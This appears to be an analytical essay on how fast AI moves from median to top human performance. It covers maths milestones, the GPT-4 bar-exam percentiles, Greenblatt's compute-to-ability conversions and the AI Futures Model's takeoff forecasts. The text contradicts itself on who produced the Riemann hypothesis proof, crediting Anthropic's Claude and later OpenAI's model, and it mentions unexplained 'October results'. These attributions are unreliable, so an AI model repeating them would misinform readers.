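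The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Anthropic, Claude tried and failed to prove it in August 2026 but found a new related result. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

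| Date | What AI had achieved | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 55% on school word problems, just below children aged nine to 12 | |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the olympiad | about 4 years |
| May 2026 | The unit distance conjecture | 10 months |
| September 2026 | The Navier–Stokes problem | 4 months |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | 2 months |

If AI reached the median adult between 2021 and early 2023 and the best mathematicians in the autumn of 2026, it took about three and a half to five years to go from one to the other. The equivalent progress in chess took at least ten times as long. The shrinking gaps in the table suggest that progress sped up, but they don't prove it, because nobody knows whether the steps are equally large.

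People who knew the field well did not expect the last steps to come so quickly. *Understanding AI* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

Proving a theorem that had defeated everyone clearly shows top human ability, but it is only part of a mathematician's work. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude surpassed his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day mathematicians learned of this proof, they also learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, which they are still checking. If it is correct,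 at least one person could do what Claude and Alpöge did, though hardly anyone could match the number and variety of the October results.

### The bar exam and a change of reference group

AI can also seem to cross the human range faster than it did if it is compared with unusually weak performers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this score at about the 90th percentile and the previous model's at about the 10th. On those figures, AI had crossed most of the range of aspiring lawyers in one model generation.

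Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that the 90th percentile roughly matched results from Illinois in February. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it the previous July, so they score lower than most candidates. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

| Reference group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
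|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in February | about 90th | |
| People taking the exam in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. On a normal curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 SDs above the average and the 48th is slightly below it. In 2023, someone comparing GPT-4 with the February group would have concluded that AI had nearly finished crossing the range, while someone comparing it with qualified lawyers would have concluded that it was halfway, and still near the bottom on essays. Martínez had to estimate the last two rows using statistical assumptions, but GPT-4 drops by more than 20 percentile points on the July results alone.

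GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score matters only as history. But a change in the comparison group can distort any estimate of how long AI took to move from one percentile to another. If early results compare AI with a weak group and later ones with a strong group, AI will seem to have slowed down in the middle of the range even if it improved steadily.

### Yudkowsky's concession and the olympiad bet

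In 2025 a user on X wrote that recent years had shown the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance" and blamed this partly on "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that AI had crossed the gap in less than 7% of its 75-year history and that he had won a bet on the subject.

Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, about the time since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Yudkowsky added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. If so, AI took about two and a half years to get from that level to the Riemann hypothesis, or about 3% of its history.

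Those percentages make the crossing sound quick partly because AI's early decades were so slow. Researchers in the 1950s had computers with very little power, so the years AI spent far below the human level are a poor guide to how long the next stage should take. The percentage also depends on the task. In chess, the crossing took AI 49 years, about two thirds of the same 75 years.

The concession puzzled some readers because they thought the chart was about the vast space above Einstein, about which recent AI models provide little evidence. Yudkowsky confirmed that his mistake was underestimating how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

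In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would at some point make a fast, local leap to far beyond human ability, and defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Scott Alexander later illustrated such a leap with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Language models' progress has instead taken years. However, Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about AI that improves itself, and people still did much of the work of improving these models.

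The bet was with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to progress more smoothly. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Both thought it would probably not happen, and Yudkowsky won because he gave it the higher probability. He considered the result about twice as likely as Christiano did, so it is modest evidence in his favour, enough to roughly double the odds that he has the better model. Christiano has done better on some other points, such as expecting AI to attract huge investment and revenue before it reached human level.

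Someone could win the bet and still have been wrong about the chart. AI took about four years to go from school problems to olympiad gold, which was faster than Christiano expected but much slower than many readers expected from the chart.

### Why did it take years?

One explanation for this pace is that language models first learned by imitating people. Developers trained them to predict text from the internet, most of which ordinary people wrote. It is much harder to collect enough brilliant work than enough ordinary writing, so a model could quickly reach a typical human level and then slow down. If so, the slowdown comes from the training method, and a different kind of AI might go from typical to the best human performance much faster.

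The theory predicts a slowdown once models reach the level of their training text. Critics reply that some measures show none. For example, the length of the software tasks AI can complete kept growing at least as fast after developers began to rely less on imitation and more on rewarding models for correct answers. In mathematics, the fastest progress came after models were already far better than ordinary people. That progress may support a version of the theory, because a computer can check a proof, and models can then learn from their own successful attempts instead of from human examples.

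Another explanation is that broad knowledge made up for weaker reasoning. A language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, including many worked solutions to problems, so it might match a clever person on a familiar kind of problem but be much worse at learning something new. More knowledge brings only gradual gains, so AI would move slowly through the human range, even if a small improvement in reasoning could take a mind from the bottom of that range to the top.

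Game programs fit this description, since AlphaGo needed vastly more practice than Lee Sedol. But developers had little reason to make such programs learn from fewer games, because a computer can easily generate more. The programs' neural networks are also far smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. Their slow learning may therefore result from how people built them, rather than from a basic weakness of machines.

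The mathematical results don't show how much OpenAI's model relied on broad knowledge and how much on reasoning. Before the full Riemann proof, the model proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. That sounds like the work of an unusually well-read researcher, although seeing how to combine the ideas also takes reasoning. Keating's first impression was that the later proof of the full hypothesis was quite different, but it is so long that mathematicians are still working out which of its ideas are new.

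The simplest explanation is that the human range is wide. The other two explanations can't account for the decades that 20th-century chess programs took to cross it, since those programs didn't imitate average players or have broad knowledge of the world. But, as Barnett argued, practice explains much of the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner.

Some defenders of the chart say it has not yet faced a fair test, because language models differ so much from human minds that even the early ones never really had the intelligence of a village idiot. They may have lacked some of his basic abilities while knowing more than Einstein. The chart could then still be right about a future AI that thinks more as people do. This may be true, but then the rapid progress in mathematics can't count as evidence for the chart either. Anyone who takes this view should say in advance what kind of system would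 be a fair test.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing two subjects in which people vary by similar amounts, only one of which has answers that a computer can check. If imitation is the main obstacle, AI should take much less time to pass the best people in the checkable subject. If the width of the human range is the main obstacle, it should take about equally long in both. AI has proved new theorems, but when judging research proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts less often than other experts did. This contrast hints at the first pattern, though people may not vary by similar amounts in the two cases.

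To test the role of knowledge, researchers could give people and AI systems an unfamiliar task and the same amount of practice, then measure how quickly each improves. An AI that depends mainly on knowledge should do well at first on anything that resembles its training, but gain less from each attempt. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to this test, and GPT-6 Astra plays them better than the median person. This is evidence against the idea that today's best models are slow learners in general. However, the games are too short to test the kind of learning a person does over months in a new job.

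The gap between ordinary and best human performance is easier to study within a single training run, where the method stays the same and progress doesn't depend on new ideas. A developer can save copies of a model as it trains, test each one against people, and record what share of the training falls between the ordinary level and the best. If that share is small for many tasks and several kinds of AI, people are close together as measured by the training a machine needs. If it is large even when the model learns without human examples, the distance that Yudkowsky underestimated is a real feature of those tasks.

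## How much computing power separates an average professional from the best?

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends partly on how much companies spend. A company that buys chips faster may match the best programmers sooner, even though the gap between the best and ordinary programmers hasn't changed. Some forecasters therefore measure the gap in computing power. They ask how many times as much computation it would take to train an AI that matches the best professional as one that matches the median. The evidence supports answers from about seven to more than 100,000 times.

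### Effective compute

Adding up computation isn't enough, because better software gets more out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how researchers usually combine the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software

Suppose better algorithms and training data let a company train a model as good as last year's with a fifth of the computation. Its efficiency has risen fivefold. If it also uses twice as much computation as last year, its effective compute has risen tenfold, because the old methods would need ten times last year's computation to get the same result.

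Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to convert such increases into differences between people in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in June 2025. He was thinking of a company whose AI systems have taken over its AI research. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, he guesses that the company could have all of the following:

- three times as many copies of its AI
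- copies that run 1.25 times as fast
- copies that are about 1.2 SDs more able, compared with the people in a given profession

Greenblatt says that 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above one, with huge uncertainty. A company could shift more of its effort towards ability, but many software improvements make an AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. He therefore thinks that putting all the effort into ability would raise the figure only to 1.3 or 1.4.

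### A profession of two million people

To show what these SDs mean, Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members whose ability follows a normal curve. To describe ability above that of the best member, he imagines many Earths, each with two million people in the profession, and picks the best person from all of them.

| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
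| +1 | about 320,000th |
| +2 | about 46,000th |
| +3 | about 2,700th |
| +4 | 63rd |
| +5 | best on two Earths |
| +6 | best on 500 Earths |
| +7 | best on 400,000 Earths |
| +11 | best on about 3 billion trillion Earths |

The best person in the profession is therefore roughly 5 SDs above the median. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, an AI needs 5/1.2 ≈ 4.2 tenfold increases, or about 15,000 times as much, to get from the median to the best.

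Greenblatt's median guess is that AI systems in charge of a company's research would use better software to achieve six tenfold increases in effective computing power in their first year. He assumes they start about 0.5 SDs below the best people in AI research and 1 SD below in other research fields. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, they would gain 7.2 SDs and end up a little over 6 SDs above the best person, or about +11 in the table. He suspects that human ability tops out somewhere between +7 and +9, in which case no number of Earths would contain such a person.

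The number of copies grows too. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, which do as much work as a million researchers. He ends with 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equal to 4 billion researchers. He rounded up at each step, and without the rounding his multipliers give about 2.8 billion.

### Exams and contests

Greenblatt's first piece of evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams that many people take. He converted each model's percentile into SDs and subtracted:

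| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics (college entrance) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative (graduate entrance) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus (advanced high school course) | 1.9 SDs |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so each tenfold increase adds 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. This figure depends heavily on the exam, since the SAT alone would give as little as 0.3 and calculus as much as 1.9. OpenAI's original percentiles for the bar exam, which Greenblatt doesn't list, would put the two models 2.6 SDs apart.

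He then compared o1-preview, o1 and o3, three OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. That again gives about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

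One reader objected that this counts only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises problems and gets rewards for correct answers. Suppose this stage took 1% as much computation as the earlier training for o1-preview, 10% for o1 and 100% for o3. Total computation would only have doubled while performance rose by 2 SDs, so the gain per tenfold increase in total computation would be more than 6 SDs. Greenblatt replied that most of the improvement on such problems probably came from the extra reinforcement learning, so leaving out the earlier stage should only mildly underestimate the gain.

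### Evidence for a narrower range

The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved much faster. Greenblatt estimates from a published chart of one training run that, between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs with a little less than three times the computation, or roughly 4 SDs per tenfold increase.

Comparing two moments in a single training run can exaggerate the speed of progress, partly because developers usually adjust the learning process towards the end in a way that boosts performance. A larger version of the program also seems to have needed more computation to reach the same two levels. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 standard deviations for Go, and thinks the figure might be nearer 1 if the program couldn't search possible moves while playing.

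The highest estimates come from extending the correlation between brain size and IQ, as Grace did in her comparison with chess programs. Greenblatt takes an SD of brain volume to be about 12% of the average, and a brain one SD larger to go with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. Increasing a brain's volume by 12% twenty times would make it about ten times as large, so if computation is proportional to volume:

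gain per tenfold increase = 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ

The gain per tenfold increase in computation is smaller if brain volume corresponds to the size of an AI model. Developers normally train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, which takes 100 times the computation. The same 6 SDs would then come from two tenfold increases, at 3 SDs each. Overall, Greenblatt estimates 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase from brain size. The correlation may be misleading, because ageing and harmful mutations can shrink a brain and also damage it in other ways. He gives this comparison less weight than the results from AI, but it raises his guess above 1 SD.

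tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, made a separate estimate from neuron counts. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases.) It has five steps:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has an SD of up to 17% of the average.
2. Brain volume, a stand-in for neuron count, explains at least 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. That is a correlation of √0.05 = 0.22.
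3. If neurons explained all of the variance, their spread would have to be 1/0.22, or about 4.5, times as large. The SD would then be 76% of the average.
4. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above average, and so have the equivalent of 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the average number of neurons.
5. An AI model with six times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs about 36 times as much training computation.

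On this estimate, only about a 30-fold increase in computing power (1.5 orders of magnitude) separates the median person from a world-historical genius, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

The formula in the fourth step gives a negative number of neurons to anyone more than 1.3 SDs below average, which is nearly one person in ten. Doubling the equivalent number of neurons for each SD of intelligence, instead of adding a fixed number, avoids this. The genius then has about 96 times as many neurons as the median person and needs about 9,200 times the computation. That is about four tenfold increases in computation instead of 1.5, or one for about every 1.6 SDs.

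A reader of the post raised this choice between adding and multiplying. The reader tickybob defended adding because intelligence test scores are close to a normal curve, but another reader pointed out that test publishers produce that shape themselves.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson earlier used brain size and neuron number to estimate that the difference between "dumb" and "smart" people is equivalent to less than a tenfold increase in computing power. Using this and other evidence, he estimated that an AI able to do 20% of human jobs would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute to do all of them, most likely around 10,000 times.

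The table shows what each figure implies for the distance from the median professional to the best of two million, taken as 5 SDs.

| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase | Compute needed to go from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, and the o1 and o3 models | about 1 | 100,000 times |
| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 15,000 times |
| Neuron counts, multiplying | 1.6 | 1,300 times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 18 to 320 times |
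| Neuron counts, adding | about 4 | 16 times |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 7 to 320 times |

### How the shape of the tail changes the answer

Greenblatt also considers a model based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. An AI that was the 2,000th-best programmer would become the 100th-best. He proposes this model only for AIs that are already in about the top quarter.

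The two models assume different tails. If x is the number of tenfold increases since an AI matched the median professional, the share of people who are still better than the AI falls roughly in proportion to

- 10^(−1.3x) in the rank model
- 10^(−0.31x²) in the SD model

The first is an exponential tail and the second is the tail of a normal curve, which eventually falls much faster.

The two models give similar totals for the distance across the human range. If we extend the rank model down to the median, an AI needs 4.6 tenfold increases in computing power to become the best of two million, compared with 4.2 in the SD model. Their predictions for what happens next differ much more. The table starts with an AI that ranks 63rd, or +4 SDs.

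| Tenfold increases | SD model | Rank model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0: 63rd | +4.0: 63rd |
| 1 | +5.2: best on 5 Earths | +4.7: 3rd |
| 2 | +6.4: best on 6,400 Earths | +5.2: best on 6 Earths |
| 3 | +7.6: best on 34 million Earths | +5.8: best on 130 Earths |
| 6 | +11.2: best on 20 billion trillion Earths | +7.1: best on a million Earths |

Both models start with the same AI and apply six tenfold increases in effective compute. The AI ends up about 6 SDs above the best person in one model and about 2 SDs above in the other.

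Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall. He thinks the rank model may be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has taken longer to cross that part than the SD model would predict. But he thinks the rank model predicts too little progress beyond the best human. In Go, for example, he guesses that the best program developers could make today would be three to eight tenfold increases past the point where programs first beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. After three tenfold increases, the rank model would predict a program only as good as the best player from 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 Earths.

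Go may be an unusually favourable case, since a program can keep improving by playing against itself. In research, we have no results from anyone far better than the best person, so we can't tell which tail is right. Even an AI known to be at +11 might not be much more useful than one at +7. Greenblatt accepts that extra ability could bring rapidly diminishing returns in some fields, perhaps starting only slightly above the human range.

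### Problems with the conversion

Greenblatt bases all his estimates from language models on just five of them. Exam results show how AI compares with everyone who takes the exams, but he applies them to people within a profession. He admits that this is messy but doesn't think it matters much compared with the other errors.

The gap in computing power could be much smaller in a highly selected profession, where IQs vary less. The IQs of Cambridge scientists tested in the 1960s had an SD of 6.3 points, compared with 15 for the whole population, so a gain of 1 SD on the population's scale would be 2.4 SDs among those scientists. If each tenfold increase in computing power gave an AI that gain, it would need only about two increases, instead of five, to go from the median scientist to one 5 SDs above. However, a scientist's work also depends on skills that IQ tests don't measure, which may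 vary much more.

Effective compute is also hard to measure. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, has a best guess that better software makes training about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match existing models falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If GPT-4 had 100 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, instead of 10 to 30 times, the exam results would imply a gain of only 0.6 SDs per tenfold increase.

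A single multiplier may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The efficiency gain from switching to transformers therefore depends on the size of the model being trained.

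This matters for Greenblatt's scenario, where software provides a millionfold increase in one year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 came from two changes that help more at larger scales. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers might need far more hardware to get the full benefit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that computation explains most of the performance of the leading models. Still, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could go through another six to 16 tenfold improvements after AI automates AI research. Greenblatt's millionfold increase equals six of these, the bottom of that range, though he expects them within a year.

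### Checking the figure of one SD

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a rough check possible. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, using a formula similar to Rasch's. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper examines three families of Llama models, each made up of different-sized models that Meta trained in the same way. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by 0.39 points, with family averages from 0.28 to 0.46.

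General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to a slightly modified version of this scale in 2026. An average person scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the subject 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. At 0.39 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the two-point gap between the expert and the top performer equals about 5.1 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase then corresponds to almost exactly 1 SD if top performers are 5 SDs above the typical expert, or 0.6 SD if they are only 3 SDs above.

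The close match with Greenblatt's figure is weak evidence because there is so little human data. The lab lists only two scores for top performers. One is a mathematics olympiad champion's 90% on a set of contest problems, a score the leading models of 2025 had already beaten. The other is a top player's score in GeoBench, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. The high figure of 4.53 therefore presumably comes mostly from GeoBench. The lab also had to remove eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. When it included them, the average person ranked above the experts.

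The lab projected that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027. In mathematics, AI surpassed the best people about a year earlier, roughly three and a half to five years after it matched the median adult. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. The best of 8 billion people is about 6.4 SDs above average, so these figures imply a gain of 1.1 to 1.6 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute. But if software has become ten times as efficient each year while training compute has grown fourfold, effective compute has grown 40-fold a year, and the gain is only 0.8 to 1.1 SDs. Neither calculation counts the large amounts of computing power that AI used while working on the hardest problems.

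A reader of Greenblatt's post collected results from a virology test that ranks AI models against human experts. The best model's rank rose from the 61st percentile in February 2024 to the 94th in April 2025, a gain of about 1.3 SDs in 14 months. That is 0.9 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute if compute grew 15-fold a year, or 0.7 if it grew 40-fold.

These checks suggest that recent language models have gained around 1 SD per tenfold increase in computing power, well below the estimates from brains and Go. But individual skills can differ widely from this average. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026. This six-point gap is larger than Astra's four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model.

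Greenblatt's comparisons are also becoming harder to repeat. Google DeepMind (2025) said that a version of its Gemini model performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers on past contest problems. Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) noted that a newer version reached a rating of 3455 on the site in February 2026, well inside the highest rank for human players. Very few people are good enough to compare with a model at that level, and companies often don't publish how much computation they used.

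Greenblatt suggests another method that avoids estimating effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. If automated research then achieves five years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, AI should improve by a further 5/2 = 2.5 times that gap. He puts the median employee at +1.5 SDs in a field of two million and the best few at +4.5, so the gap is 3 SDs and the gain is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 he gets from effective compute.

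This method needs data that will exist only once AI has crossed that gap, and forecasters would have to adjust for any help AI gives researchers along the way. If AI crossed the gap in one year because its help had already tripled the pace of progress, the gap would represent three years of ordinary progress. Another five years' worth of ordinary progress would then move AI only 1.7 times the size of the gap, or 5 SDs.

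## How does the gap between median and top researchers change AI forecasts?

Once AI systems do all of a company's AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good they are at it. A forecaster then needs to know how much faster research would go if the AI improved from the level of the company's median researcher to that of its best. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, includes this gap as an input. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing the best humans in about a year.

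The model simulates a leading AI company many times, with different inputs each time. Some inputs are based on data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

### Three stages and five milestones

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the top human researcher's. The SAR can also do all the coding, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

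In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Two of the later milestones use the gap between ordinary and outstanding people as a measure.

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do as much as the company's human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers |
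| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model places the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile of researchers at AI companies, about 3.1 SDs above the median. Rounding that to 3 puts the Superintelligent AI Researcher 9 SDs above the median. On a normal curve, only about one researcher in 9 billion billion would be that good, so the modellers imagine drawing researchers from many copies of Earth, as Greenblatt does.

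The median member of a very selective profession is already close to the best, so doubling the gap between them would set an easier target than in a less selective profession. The model's definition of superintelligence therefore uses the median there would be if everyone who takes the SAT had trained for the job.

In practice, a system counts as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. The group says its conversion from research skill to these general abilities is very rough.

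### When will AI take over the coding?

The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a single input about task length could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. This part of the model was based on data from METR itself, a research group that measures AI capabilities.

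Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put most weight on a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI as without it. In a simple version, they assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

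Nobody knows the current uplift precisely. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic, the average answer was 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, starting at 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder to the spring of 2029, and starting at 4 would bring it forward to the autumn of 2027.

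The gap between median and top researchers hardly affects any of these dates. It becomes important when AI starts to choose the experiments.

### What is the best researcher's taste worth?

The model's median-to-top taste multiplier is the ratio of the value the top researcher gets from each chosen experiment to the value the median researcher gets. Eli Lifland, one of the model's main developers, put it at 3.7 and raised his estimate to 4 in August 2026.

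The model assumes that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. If M is the multiplier and s is the number of SDs above the median, and the top researcher is at +3, then

taste = M^(s/3)

If the best researchers are three SDs above the median and have 3.7 times the median taste, each SD multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3), or about 1.55. Average taste is slightly higher than median taste because the best researchers pull the average up. The logarithm of taste has an SD of ln(3.7)/3 = 0.436, so the average is e^(0.436²/2), or about 1.1 times the median. If a company raised all its researchers to the level of the best, their average taste would rise by a factor of 3.7/1.1, or about 3.4.

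As AI improves, the model replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's, then averages the resulting group. The table shows how this works with a multiplier of 3.7.

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste (median researcher = 1) | Company's average taste | Gain over a company without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 1.1 | |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 times |
| +1 SD | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
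| +2 SDs | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 times |
| +3 SDs (SAR) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 times |
| +9 SDs (Superintelligent AI Researcher) | 50 | 50 | 46 times |

An AI with the taste of a median researcher can replace half the staff, but it raises the company's average taste by only about 12%. Most of the gain within the human range comes as the AI moves from the median to the top.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he expects research taste to matter more than coding in a very fast takeoff, because a company with unlimited coding but the taste of today's researchers would still have to wait for computers to run its experiments. He recalls that the maximum speed-up from coding in the model is about 15 times. Better taste gets more from every experiment, so a shortage of computers doesn't limit it in the same way.

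A 3.4-fold gain doesn't make progress 3.4 times as fast forever, because each further improvement in software is harder to find. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* wrongly assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would keep progress at twice its old pace indefinitely. Correcting that mistake and lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems help delayed the predicted arrival of superhuman coding by about two years.

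### When does better taste speed up its own improvement?

The other input that uses the human distribution is the rate at which AI taste improves, measured in human SDs per year of progress at the pace before AI began to speed up research. Lifland raised this rate from 2.1 to 2.3 in August. At 2.3, an AI would need about 1.3 years of progress at that pace to get from the level of the median researcher to that of the top one.

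Better taste leads to better software, which in turn gives the next AI better taste. To work out whether this cycle speeds up or slows down, the model uses two numbers:

- m measures how much taste gains from better software. When software becomes ten times as efficient, taste rises by a factor of 10^m.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To make software ten times as efficient, the company must increase all the research it has ever done by a factor of 10^β.

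In the median case of the December 2025 version, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. (The value of m implies about 1.3 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, close to Greenblatt's 1.2.) We can follow one turn of the cycle:

1. To double taste, the company must make its software 2^(1/0.248), or about 16, times as efficient.
2. This requires it to increase its total research by a factor of 16^0.315, or about 2.4.
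3. With twice the taste, the AI adds to that total twice as fast as before.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2.4/2, or 1.2, times as long as the last.

More generally,

length of each doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is greater than β, this ratio is below one and each doubling takes less time than the last. The group calls this a taste-only singularity, because it can happen without extra computers or better coding. It happened in 38% of the December simulations. In 17%, progress accelerated at least as sharply as in the original *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

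Progress can still be fast even if each doubling of taste takes longer than the last. Getting from a SAR to a Superintelligent AI Researcher takes slightly less than four doublings. If the first takes six months, four take about 15 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and about 32 months when each takes 1.2 times as long. The full model also includes growing supplies of computers and further gains in coding, which shorten these times. With Lifland's inputs, it gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years.

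The size of the human gap affects m directly. If each SD of taste is worth more, an AI that gains the same number of SDs gets more out of its experiments. The table shows what the formula gives with the forecasters' own values when β and everything else stay as they were in December. The last column gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, a date that depends mostly on coding.

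| Forecaster | Taste multiplier | SDs gained per year | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.20 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.07 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.92 | January 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0.89 | November 2027 |

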